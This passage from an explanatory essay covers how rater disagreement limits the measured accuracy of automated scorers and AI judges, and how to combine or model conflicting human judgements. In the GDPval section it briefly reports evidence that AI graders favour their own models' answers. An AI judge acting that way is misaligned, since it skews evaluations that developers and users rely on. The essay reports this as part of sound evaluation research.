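Uto then estimated the same quantities for two public collections. One is the eight-topic collection on which his fine-tuned BERT model and the two human raters had almost the same average kappa. The other contains essays by learners of English, each scored separately on six traits by two raters drawn at random from a pool of 26. He also listed other researchers' published results for stronger models.

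| Average quadratic-weighted kappa | Eight-topic collection | Learners' essays |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters with each other | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| BERT model | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Human-like level | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Stronger published model | 0.817 | 0.685 |
| Ceiling for a perfect predictor | 0.926 | 0.816 |

On the learners' essays, the stronger model scores well above the agreement between the two raters and beats the human-like level on all six traits. On the eight-topic collection, BERT ties with the raters overall, but its results vary widely by topic. It reached 0.803 on the first topic, against the raters' 0.721, but 0.698 on the second, against their 0.814. BERT beat the human-like level on three of the eight topics, and the stronger model did so on five.

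The published results for the stronger models aren't strictly comparable with the ceilings, because one team used slightly different target scores and the other divided the essays differently. But BERT went through Uto's own procedure, and it beat the agreement between the raters on five topics and five traits. A model can therefore exceed the agreement between experts in practice as well as in theory, though no model in either collection reached the ceiling for a perfect predictor.

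### Eighty raters for every speech

Most collections have two or three raters per item, which leaves the ceiling as an estimate that nobody can check directly. An archive of 140 short English speeches, from a project called ICNALE, is an exception. In each speech a person role-plays a conversation about a part-time job, and about 80 trained raters scored every one from 0 to 10 on ten criteria. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, applied Uto's formulas to it. For fluency, the reliability of a single rater is only 0.371, and the formulas then give these values:

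| Raters averaged | Reliability of the average | Human-like level | Ceiling for a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Going from one rater to ten raises the ceiling by 0.31, but adding another seventy raises it by only 0.07. The human-like level rises much more slowly because comparing the scorer with more people does not reduce the scorer's own errors.

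A panel of 80 raters is large enough to test the predicted human-like level. Uehara correlated each rater's fluency scores with the consensus, which is the panel's average. These correlations averaged 0.62, close to the predicted 0.60. Pairs of raters correlated at only 0.39 on average, so a researcher who treated 0.39 as a ceiling would have been wrong by more than half the scale.

Uehara also built an automatic scorer. Its main part combines five measurements: the share of time the speaker is silent, the number of words between pauses, the speaking rate, the frequency of long pauses, and the speech-recognition software's confidence score for the words it identified. Following earlier research on fluency, Uehara decided in advance whether each measurement should count for or against the speaker, then took a simple average of the standardised measurements. The result correlated with the consensus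 at 0.764. Adding a fluency score from DeepSeek, a language model prompted to read the transcript, raised the correlation to 0.818.

Uehara used the ratings only to evaluate the scorer, not to train it. The scorer agreed with the consensus more closely than 81% of the raters did. The comparison is fair because it measures both the scorer and each rater against a panel average. However, the 0.62 given for the typical rater is a mean, lowered by some weak raters. The median rater reached 0.73 and the best 0.88. The test also covers only 130 speeches and comes from one author at a company, Aflo Technologies, so independent replication would be valuable.

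A scorer that measures mostly pauses can thus predict the panel's average better than most of its members can. The timing measurements alone also correlated at 0.69 with the raters' scores for logicality, although they contain no information about the speaker's logic. Beating a typical rater therefore requires accurate prediction but not much understanding of the speech.

The number of raters also changes how good a scorer looks. By the archive's figures, the same scorer would have correlated at about 0.50 with a single rater's scores and about 0.61 with the average of two. Dividing the measured correlation by the ceiling removes most of this effect. The result, here 0.818 / 0.99 ≈ 0.83, estimates the correlation with the true score.

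### The same limits for choices

The argument also works when experts choose between two items. Suppose one item in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it 80% of the time. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

A perfect judge always picks the better item, so it agrees with any one expert 80% of the time. Against the majority of three experts it does better still, because the majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

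0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

Suppose experts make errors independently and each is right on 80% of pairs. A fourth expert would then agree with the majority of the first three on only 74% of pairs. With five experts in the panel, a perfect judge would agree with the majority on 94% of pairs.

We don't know in advance how often experts are right, but we can estimate it from how often they agree. If two equally good experts agree on a share m of pairs, each is right with probability (1 + √(2m − 1)) / 2. This is equivalent to the formula from cultural consensus theory, where 2m − 1 is the square of the experts' competence. The screened contractors who compared answers for OpenAI in 2022 agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. On these assumptions, a perfect judge would have agreed with any one of them on about 84%.

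### Limits on learning

The ceilings apply to the test. If each of a million test essays had only one examiner's mark, a perfect model would still correlate with those marks at 0.80. Adding essays would only make that figure more precise. To raise it, the board would need more examiners per essay.

In training, by contrast, errors in the labels can cancel across essays. Suppose the training set contains 100 essays that look alike to the model, each marked by one examiner with a typical error of 1.5 points. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average mark, which has a typical error of 0.15 points. The model's estimate for the group can therefore be far more accurate than a typical mark it learned from.

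Two other sources of error remain. The 100 essays may differ in quality in ways the model doesn't detect, and more marks won't fix that. When the training set is small, the model may also fit the examiners' errors as if they were part of the standard. Rater noise mainly increases the number of marks needed to learn the standard. Halving the error in a group's average takes four times as many marks, but the noise sets no fixed limit on accuracy.

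Rater disagreement is also a poor explanation for results far below the ceiling it sets. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, built a system that estimates how safe a street feels from photographs. They tested it against 3,669 ratings of 494 images from ordinary people in the two English locations where the system would run. The system's estimates correlated with the ratings at 0.262, against a ceiling of 0.737 set by the raters' disagreement. A version that performed 44% better on the development benchmark did no better in the field, at 0.250. Parkinson and colleagues suspect the shortfall came from the training data, which consisted of 49 images from elsewhere.

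More labels don't remove errors that all qualified raters share, because these errors are part of the true score. If every examiner overrates essays with many quotations, a model trained on their marks will learn the same preference, and this will increase its measured agreement with them. If a later outcome is available, it may show that another model is right more often than the experts.

Uto instead describes shared bias as leftover error that makes the real ceiling lower than the formula suggests. The two descriptions fit different cases, and Uto's applies when only the raters who marked the collection share the bias, perhaps because one chief examiner trained them all. The bias is then not part of the true score in the wider profession.

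Suppose that the earlier examiners, whose errors had a variance of 2.25, both picked up a taste for quotations in training, and that this taste accounts for 1 of the 2.25. Their marks would then correlate at 0.80 instead of 0.64. The board would conclude that they had become more reliable, and would use the formula to calculate a ceiling of 0.94 for a model's correlation with their average mark. But a model that predicted the profession's true scores exactly would reach only 0.84, while one that had also learned the taste for quotations would reach 0.94 and look clearly superior. Testing on marks from the same examiners can't reveal the problem, so if the board suspects a shared taste, it needs some marks from examiners who were trained differently.

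### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption that matters most is that raters' errors are independent, and it often fails in practice. Raters who train together or discuss their scores agree more, and the formulas count the extra agreement as reliability. A model that scores above the estimated ceiling has not necessarily achieved anything remarkable, because the estimate may be wrong or test essays may have leaked into the training data.

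The formulas for choices also assume that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that the experts are always right on half of the pairs and right only 60% of the time on the other half. They are still right 80% of the time overall, but they now agree with each other on 76% of pairs. Working backwards from 76% agreement gives an estimated accuracy of 86% and predicts that a perfect judge would match the majority of three experts on 95% of pairs. The real figure is 82%, because even the majority is often wrong on the hard pairs, which can't be seen from the average agreement. This problem affects scores on a scale less, since the correlation formula needs only the average size of the error. The ceiling is still lower for the hard essays alone than for the whole set.

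Doctors agree more about some medical answers than others. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of chatbots' medical answers, includes 60,896 verdicts by doctors on whether an answer met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the doctors split on 22.5% of cases. About 77% of all verdicts were positive, so two doctors would agree on roughly 65% of cases by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement gives a kappa of somewhat under 0.4. The splits were concentrated on borderline answers, partly because Borgohain and Mariathas judged how good an answer was from the same verdicts, and an answer with a middling average must have split the doctors. A smaller effect remained when they estimated each answer's quality without the verdict being examined.

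Differences in leniency between doctors accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and dropping the votes of seven unusual doctors barely changed the rate of disagreement, so poor raters were not the main problem. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a case more than doubled the odds of a split, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect on those odds. The ceiling on agreement therefore depends partly on how the developers set up the task. Giving the doctors fuller information would probably raise it a little, though missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the disagreement.

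Agreement among financial analysts varies even more from one question to the next. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) paired spreadsheets in which different professionals had valued the same company, and graded each spreadsheet as if the other were the answer key. The median spreadsheet matched the other on only a third of the quantities compared. The analysts were within tolerance of each other in 66% of cases on the risk-free interest rate, which they can look up, and in 13% on the discount rate, which calls for judgement. In 14 comparisons of share price based on the same year's accounts, no pair agreed to within 10%.

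A single expert's answer is a very weak target for questions of the second kind, but analysts may still share a standard. Lu and colleagues then built a test that checks whether such quantities fall within the range seen in professional practice. Senior analysts averaged 88.3 points, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. This order is partly to be expected because the test was built on professionals' work, but the scores suggest that experienced analysts share a sense of what is reasonable even when they choose different numbers. Averaging those numbers into one true score would miss this agreement about what is reasonable.

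Having few raters makes all of these problems harder to detect. Half or more of the HealthBench cases had only two doctors, so a split leaves no majority. With two raters, a developer also can't tell which is better. A correlation of 0.45 between them could come from two middling raters who each correlate with the true score at 0.67, or from one at 0.90 and another at 0.50. The formulas assume equal raters, but raters can be quite unequal. In the speech archive, a few raters pull the mean down to 0.62, below the median of 0.73. Weighting the better raters more heavily would raise the ceiling, but a developer needs at least three raters to identify them. Uto's ceilings also have no error bars, which he leaves to future work.

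### How current judges compare with expert panels

Many published comparisons between models and experts contain a mistake that these formulas make easy to see. They compare the model's agreement with a panel's average to the agreement between two panel members, which gives the model the easier test.

In *SciFigQual-Bench*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2026) prompted language models to rate the quality of 1,200 figures from computer-science papers on a scale from 1 to 10. At least three people had rated each figure. The best system, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, came within one point of the raters' mean on 93.4% of figures, while two raters came within one point of each other on only 71.5%. The researchers warn against misreading these percentages.

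Closeness to the mean rating is very weak evidence of the model's skill here, even though it makes the model look superhuman. Nearly all published figures are fairly good, so a program that ignored the image and always answered 8.13 would have come within one point of the mean on 87.9% of figures. Its average error would have been 0.57 points, smaller than the 0.70 points by which a human rater differed from the mean of the other raters.

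Rank order is more informative, because a model that always gives the same answer can't rank anything. The model's rankings correlated with the raters' mean at 0.60. The raters' agreement was a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, which can serve as a rough estimate of a single rater's reliability. With three raters per figure, Uto's formulas give a human-like level of about 0.62 and a ceiling of about 0.87. By this estimate, the model was roughly as good as one more rater. The raters had training in the task, but Deng and colleagues didn't record their credentials and don't call them experts.

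OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested models on realistic work from 44 occupations, such as legal memos and engineering designs. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The team also trained an automatic grader, starting from GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. On average, the grader agreed with a human expert 65.7% of the time, while two human experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a definite preference as half an agreement. This comparison is fairer because both figures measure agreement between one judge and another.

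The five-point gap in agreement understates the difference in accuracy between the grader and the experts. If we ignore ties and assume that all comparisons were equally hard, 70.8% agreement between experts means that each expert picked the better piece of work about 82% of the time, and the grader about 74% of the time. These figures are rough because some comparisons were easier than others. Experts agreed more often with each other and with the grader on the work of weaker models, which is easier to tell from a professional's. The grader also did worse when it judged the output of OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models favour their own answers. They left out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't grade them reliably.

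| Study and judge | Trained or only prompted | Who ran it | Judge compared with people | People compared with each other | Like with like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues: grader made from GPT-5 | Trained | OpenAI | 65.7% with one expert | 70.8% between two experts | Yes |
| HealthBench, as Borgohain and Mariathas report it: GPT-4.1 | Only prompted | OpenAI | 55–75% with doctors | 55–75% between doctors | Yes |
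| Deng and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol | Only prompted | Universities in Hong Kong, Australia and China | 93.4% within a point of the raters' mean | 71.5% within a point of each other | No |
| Uehara: speech timing and DeepSeek | Fixed rule and a prompted model | Aflo Technologies | 0.82 with the panel average | 0.62, mean rater with the panel average | Yes |

The HealthBench result looks like a tie, and under the assumptions above it means the prompted model was about as accurate as one more doctor. A perfect judge would have agreed with the doctors more often than they agreed with one another. OpenAI ran both this test and GDPval on its own models, so neither is independent evidence. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in both tests and might do better.

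*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller test, which compared automatic scores with those of three human annotators on ten pieces of work. The automatic and human scores were within ten percentage points of each other in 40% of cases, compared with 46.7% for pairs of annotators. Ten pieces of work are too few to show whether these rates differ.

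A mismatched comparison can enter a study at the planning stage, before anyone collects labels. The science-search company Redpine tested its own product with a prompted model, Claude Sonnet 5, as the judge, and recruited three experts with doctorates to check the judge's verdicts. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (Dorm and Vesterbacka, 2026) describes the plan for this check. The plan is otherwise careful and fixes the sample and the minimum acceptable reliability in advance, but it compares how well the judge agrees with the experts' consensus with how well the experts agree with each other. The judge is measured against a consensus, while each expert is measured against other individuals. Comparing each expert with the consensus of the other two would have come much closer to a fair test.

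In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) asked 304 Americans how strongly they associated phrases such as "a defined jawline" with women, men and non-binary people, and compared the average ratings with the answers of 16 prompted models. They reported the models' correlations alongside both of the right benchmarks: how well a typical rater correlates with the average of the others, and the square root of the average's reliability. Both benchmarks were highest for women and lowest for non-binary people, so the same correlation would be a better result for a model on the non-binary ratings than on the ratings for women.

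## Turning many judgements into one training target

A panel gives each essay several marks, but a learned judge usually trains on one number per essay. Different ways of combining the marks can favour different essays. Suppose the pass mark is 6, and three examiners give one essay 9, 5 and 5 and another 6, 6 and 6. The first essay has the higher average, 6.3 against 6, but if the examiners vote on which essays should pass, only the second does. If they discuss the first essay, the examiner who gave it 9 may show her colleagues something they overlooked, or they may persuade her that she overrated it because of its charming opening.

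A model trained on the examiners' average scores will learn to favour essays that a few examiners love, while one trained on their majority votes will learn to favour essays that most find acceptable. Voting also discards the margin, so an essay that passes by two votes to one gets the same label as one that passes unanimously. Even with the same examiners and essays, then, the standard the model learns depends partly on how the judgements are combined.

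### Averages, votes and discussion

Averaging and voting cancel independent errors, but they don't let examiners learn what the others saw. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) measured what discussion adds when doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, a form of damage to the retina, from photographs on a five-step scale. An early sign is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that looks like a red dot.

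Three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 photographs. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until all three accepted one grade. The researchers could then compare these agreed grades with a majority vote of the specialists' original grades.

Voting and discussion gave different grades for only 113 of the 1,813 gradable photographs (quadratic-weighted kappa 0.91). But discussion raised the grade of 97 of those photographs and lowered the grade of 16. The vote had missed 12% of the cases of moderate or worse disease, and had called 58 of the 125 mild cases healthy.

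The likely reason is that a small dot is much easier to overlook than to imagine. If two of three specialists overlook it, the majority vote is "healthy", but in a discussion the third can point it out. A separate comparison supports this. Three general ophthalmologists also graded the photographs, and their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 of them. A specialist who reviewed these cases attributed 69 to missed microaneurysms and 39 to artifacts, such as dust on the lens, that can look like disease.

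The specialists created part of the standard rather than discovering it. They found that they drew the boundaries between grades in different places, so they agreed on more precise definitions and applied those. All three said afterwards that they had been more exact than doctors are in everyday practice. The project also used two definitions of swelling at the centre of the retina. In one set of photographs, fatty deposits counted if they lay within two disc diameters of the centre, and in another only if they lay within one. A consensus can therefore be more careful than ordinary expert judgement and also somewhat different from it.

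Krause and colleagues also reported a better model, as measured by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen diseased photograph above a randomly chosen healthy one. Against the consensus grades, the figure for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.942 for the team's earlier model to 0.986 for the new one. Discussion doesn't explain all of that gain, because the new model also had more training data, sharper images and a newer design. Its 1.6 million training photographs kept their undiscussed grades. The discussed grades covered 3,737 photographs, equal to 0.22% of the training set, and the researchers used them only to choose settings such as image resolution.

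The discussed grades seem to have helped with one of those choices, image resolution. For detecting mild disease or worse, sharper images raised the area under the curve from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus, but by less than 0.01 against the majority vote. A microaneurysm may fill a single pixel or less at the old resolution and about seven at the new one. A model that began to detect microaneurysms would have scored little better against grades that did not reflect them, so a developer who relied on the vote might have kept the blurrier images. The pattern did not hold for moderate or worse disease, where higher resolution alone added 0.018 against the consensus and 0.026 against the vote. The researchers left it to future work to find out whether training on discussed grades would help.

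Full discussion takes a lot of specialists' time, and many current projects do less. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, a 2025 survey of products that read eye images, covers 167 datasets used to test them. One grader labelled 17% of the datasets, two graders labelled 26% and three or more labelled 25%, while the rest had no stated number of graders. Some teams settled disputes by discussion, some by vote and others by asking a senior clinician. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a 2026 study in Liberia, two optometrists graded each patient's photographs, and a retina specialist ruled only on the cases where they differed. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, also from 2026, adds a step in which three specialists look at one another's grades and reconsider before a senior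 doctor decides.

If the senior doctor sees only the disputes, errors that both graders made enter the training target uncorrected. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, students and AI researchers checked chatbot answers to medical questions, section by section, for factual errors. The annotators disagreed about 402 sections. GPT-5, prompted to look for errors, flagged another 389 that no annotator had marked. Medical experts then reviewed a pool of 834 sections, made up mostly of these two groups, and found errors in about 84% of them. Reviewing only the annotators' disputes would have covered less than half of the pool.

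These reviewers had also read comments describing the alleged errors, which may have made them more inclined to find errors. When two medical experts reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but that is hardly better than chance when reviewers find an error almost everywhere (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.05). So a ruling by one senior reviewer is better treated as one more expert judgement than as a consensus, and Cecil and Freedman advise against treating it as the final truth.

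### Weighting raters by estimated skill

A simple vote gives a careless judge as much influence as a careful one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to weight judges when there is no answer key. The method was developed for medical records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true state may be unknown. Like cultural consensus theory, it estimates the judges' reliability and the correct answers together. But it estimates each judge's error rates separately for each true category, in a table called a confusion matrix, so it can distinguish a lenient judge from a careless one.

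Suppose a board has 2,000 essays, half of which deserve to pass, and three examiners, J, K and L. J judges 90% of good essays and 90% of bad essays correctly, and K judges 80% of each correctly. L is lenient and passes 95% of the good essays but also 60% of the bad ones. The board knows none of this and sees only the votes. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Take the majority vote on each essay as a provisional verdict.
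2. Treat the provisional verdicts as true and work out how often each examiner passes good and bad essays. With typical votes, J passes 84% of the provisionally good essays and 5% of the bad ones, while L passes 96% and 53%.
3. Use these rates to work out the probability that each essay is good, given its three votes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing. An essay with a 79% chance of being good now counts as 0.79 of a good essay and 0.21 of a bad one.

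Step 3 assumes that the examiners' errors are independent once we know whether the essay is good. The chance of a particular set of votes is then the product of the chances of each vote:

P(good | votes) ∝ P(good) × P(J's vote | good) × P(K's vote | good) × P(L's vote | good),

and the same expression with "bad" in place of "good" gives the other side of the comparison.

Consider an essay that J fails and that K and L pass. The majority passes it. After the first round, the method gives it a 79% chance of being good, and further rounds bring that down towards the value implied by the examiners' true error rates:

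good: 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.038

bad: 0.5 × 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.054

The probability that the essay is good is 0.038 / 0.092, or 41%, so the board should fail it even though two of the three examiners passed it. L's pass is weak evidence that the essay is good, because L passes most bad essays too. A fail from L would have been strong evidence that the essay is bad, because L fails bad essays eight times as often as good ones.

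Most of the method's problems come from its assumption that examiners make mistakes independently. Suppose K and L trained under the same chief examiner, now always vote alike, and are right about 70% of essays. J is still right about 90%, and her mistakes are independent of theirs. She agrees with the pair on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of essays. Because K and L always agree, the method fits the votes perfectly by treating them as infallible and J as right 66% of the time. The resulting labels are right for 70% of essays, the same as under a simple vote, but the method assigns them complete confidence and rates J, the best examiner, as the worst.

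Dawid–Skene can compare even less well with simple voting when the panel is larger. If two independent examiners who each judge 80% of essays correctly join the panel, a simple vote of all five is right 87% of the time. The Dawid–Skene solution that fits the votes best still follows the identical pair and is right 70% of the time.

Language models used as judges often share errors in this way, perhaps because they learned from similar text. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three judges, two of which share much of their training data. A method that assumes independence picks the wrong label even if it starts from each judge's true error rates. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine real models and found that their errors overlapped so much that they were worth about two independent votes. On a test of whether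 one sentence follows from another, the Dawid–Skene labels were right 70.7% of the time and the majority vote 72.0%. The two methods differed by less than a percentage point on the other three tests. On three of the four tests, the best single judge beat every way of combining the judges.

Evidence from human raters also favours the plain vote more often than one might expect. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) recommends majority voting as the default for panels of up to ten. *STAPLE*, a widely used method in medical imaging, estimates each rater's skill when combining outlines of organs and tumours. In *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), a large crowd labelled vehicles in photographs of Indian traffic, and models trained on the crowd's majority votes outperformed models trained on STAPLE labels. Estimating skill should help most when raters differ a lot in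 ability, err independently and have each judged many items. A board of three examiners from the same training course can't count on meeting any of these conditions.

Reweighting the same votes cannot show that the majority shares an error, but some outside information can. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started the procedure from 400 human-labelled examples before applying it to labels from two language models, so the initial estimates of the models' error rates had a basis other than the models' agreement with each other. *JABER* (2026) instead assigns probabilities to two explanations of any agreement, that the label is right and that the judges share a bias, and updates them as new judgements arrive.

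### Choices between two items

When experts choose between pairs, the board needs a way to turn wins and losses into scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a score u, and the probability that a rater prefers item a to item b is

P(a beats b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b))).

An item's chance of being preferred depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each item a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring item 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

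A reward model trained on comparisons normally uses this formula, and its loss is

loss = −log P(winner beats loser).

If the model gives the winner a score of 2 and the loser a score of 1, the probability it assigns to the observed choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with a strength equal to one minus the probability of the observed choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

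This works well if the raters share one standard and differ only by noise. Suppose instead that the profession has two schools. One school, with 60% of the examiners, ranks three essays A, B, C from best to worst. The other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each examiner judges every pair honestly and without error. The best-fitting scores are then 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, which imply these probabilities:

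| Pair | Examiners who prefer the first essay | Fitted probability for the first essay |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks B first, although 60% of the examiners prefer A to B. More data won't change this, because the percentages in the middle column are already exact. The model ranks the essays by how often each one wins across all its comparisons. B wins 70% of the time, A 60% and C 20%. B gains from C's presence because everyone prefers B to C, while only the larger school prefers A to C.

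If the board leaves essay C out of the collection, A comes first by 60% to 40%, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The larger school could also put A first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. B's share of wins would then fall to 40%, and A would lead with 60%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens in general. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the raters' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's school. When there is hidden context and comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs, the fitted scores rank items by their average share of wins. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that political theorists have long known can reward voters who misreport their preferences.

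A second theorem shows that disagreement is harmless if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every item. The fitted order then matches the order of the average scores that the raters would have given. A split between schools can still be a problem.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly each school holds its preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention a grant for poor students, but the information is very valuable to the minority who need the grant. Averaging usefulness scores would favour mentioning the grant, whereas comparisons favour leaving it out because most users prefer that. A further theorem shows that no method can always recover the order of the average scores from comparisons alone, because a slight preference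 and a strong one produce the same choice.

Whether B should rank first in the essay example depends on the purpose of the ranking. B might suit a board choosing a model answer, since no examiner ranked it last, but a board awarding a prize might prefer A, the first choice of most examiners. A board that first tests whether its examiners share a single standard can at least make this choice deliberately. Otherwise, the formula for the loss determines which essay ranks first.

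### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can also train on the judgements without combining them. Krause and colleagues had grades from ordinary screening centres as well as from their own ophthalmologists, and trained the model to predict each source's grade separately. This is easy when the developer knows which group each judgement came from. Otherwise, she can train the model to predict the spread of judgements instead of a single value.

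Siththaranjan and colleagues did this for comparisons. One version of their model returns two numbers for each item, a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that a beats b becomes

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the area under the normal curve to the left of a given value. Another version gives a probability to each of several possible scores, and so it can represent two separate peaks when raters split into two camps.

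They tested both on a collection of comparisons between chatbot answers. Raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. Combining the halves deliberately creates two schools, and the models had no information about which half a comparison came from. The first version still detected the mixture. The answers accounted for 89% of the variation in its scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data.

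The team then tested the models on pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs. The new models did worse when answers were compared by mean score, at 31% and 32%. Their rates fell to 20% and 13% only when the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range, at the value it would exceed 99% of the time. In effect, this rule marks down any answer that one school would strongly dislike. It may also slightly reduce accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness, which was about 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

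A predicted spread shows that examiners would disagree about an essay, but not who would take which side. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a model that predicts each rater's ratings individually. They used 107,620 social media comments that members of the public had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4, with five raters per comment and 17,280 raters in all. When the researchers reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, the raters disagreed 36% of the time.

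The model combines representations of the comment's text, the individual rater and the groups the rater belongs to, such as gender, race and political affiliation. It works much like a film recommendation system, which predicts one person's opinion from that person's past ratings and those of similar people. A developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws twelve matching raters at random, predicts each one's rating of a new comment and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result, along with how often the juries reached a different verdict.

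Jury learning's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives one answer per comment. A version given only each rater's demographic groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about the individual. A demographic label alone is therefore a poor guide to how someone will judge, which matters when choosing a jury. The standard model was also much worse for some groups than others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

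Gordon and colleagues also predicted the average rating from each of 550 ten-person panels. Their error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard model. Part of this advantage comes from using information about who sat on each panel, which the standard model lacks, so it can't adjust its prediction when a panel is unusually strict.

In a separate study, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for a hypothetical platform. The share of non-white members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that among the original raters, and these juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. That figure shows that the choice of jury has practical consequences, but not that the new verdicts were better. With jury learning, the developer still has to choose whose standard to use, but can do so openly and change the choice without collecting new labels.

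An exam board could use the same method to predict how examiners who care most about argument would mark an essay, or how the mark would change if they held four of the twelve seats on a jury. The board would need enough marks from each examiner for the model to learn her habits. The result would also depend on how accurately the model predicts each juror's marks. Taking the median over many juries protects against mistakes about a few examiners, but not against a mistake that affects nearly all of them.

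Later systems change how the model represents the raters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) divides the work among several small networks according to the rater's demographic group. It reports results at least as good as jury learning's, in about half the training time. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to reward models. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss to learn a few basic scoring functions from everyone's comparisons, along with a personal set of weights on them for each rater. In the example with two schools, one function might come to score argument and another style, and each examiner's judgements would be modelled as a weighted mixture of the two. The personal reward models can then serve as jurors.

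### The question put to the raters

All these methods take the judgements as given, but the judgements depend on how the question was worded. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of asking that ought to be equivalent. In one of its four settings, a block of flats bans dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive. Some participants looked at photographs of dogs and stated which of these features each dog had, without being told about the rule. If a participant ticked any feature, the researchers recorded a violation. Other participants read the rule and judged directly whether each dog broke it, then gave their reasons. The other settings were a dress code, a policy on school meals and guidelines for online comments. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 online workers judged every item under each condition.

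People were consistently more likely to report the features than to find a violation. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 for clothes and comments. People's answers to the two questions differed significantly on 38% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals whose features were disputed, the share was 63%.

Several simple explanations did not account for the gap. A gap remained even when the researchers told the first group about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or a school. Asking for the reasons before the verdict made no significant difference either. Participants who knew the rule were less likely to report 11 of the 12 features, which rules out the explanation that they saw the same facts but applied the rule more leniently. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the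 doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone, whereas a mistaken description seems harmless.

Models trained on the two kinds of labels differed in the same way. When tested against direct verdicts on new items, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and found too many violations. The loss in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the training data. For the comments, switching a small language model from factual labels to verdicts improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model and keeping the factual labels improved accuracy by only 2.1%.

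Exam boards face a similar choice. One board may ask examiners to tick rubric criteria and calculate a mark from the ticks, while another asks for an overall mark. The participants in this experiment were non-experts judging rule-breaking rather than quality, so the size of the gap may be different in exam marking. But a board that wants a model to reproduce overall marks has good reason to train it on overall marks, and to test it on them whatever data it was trained on.

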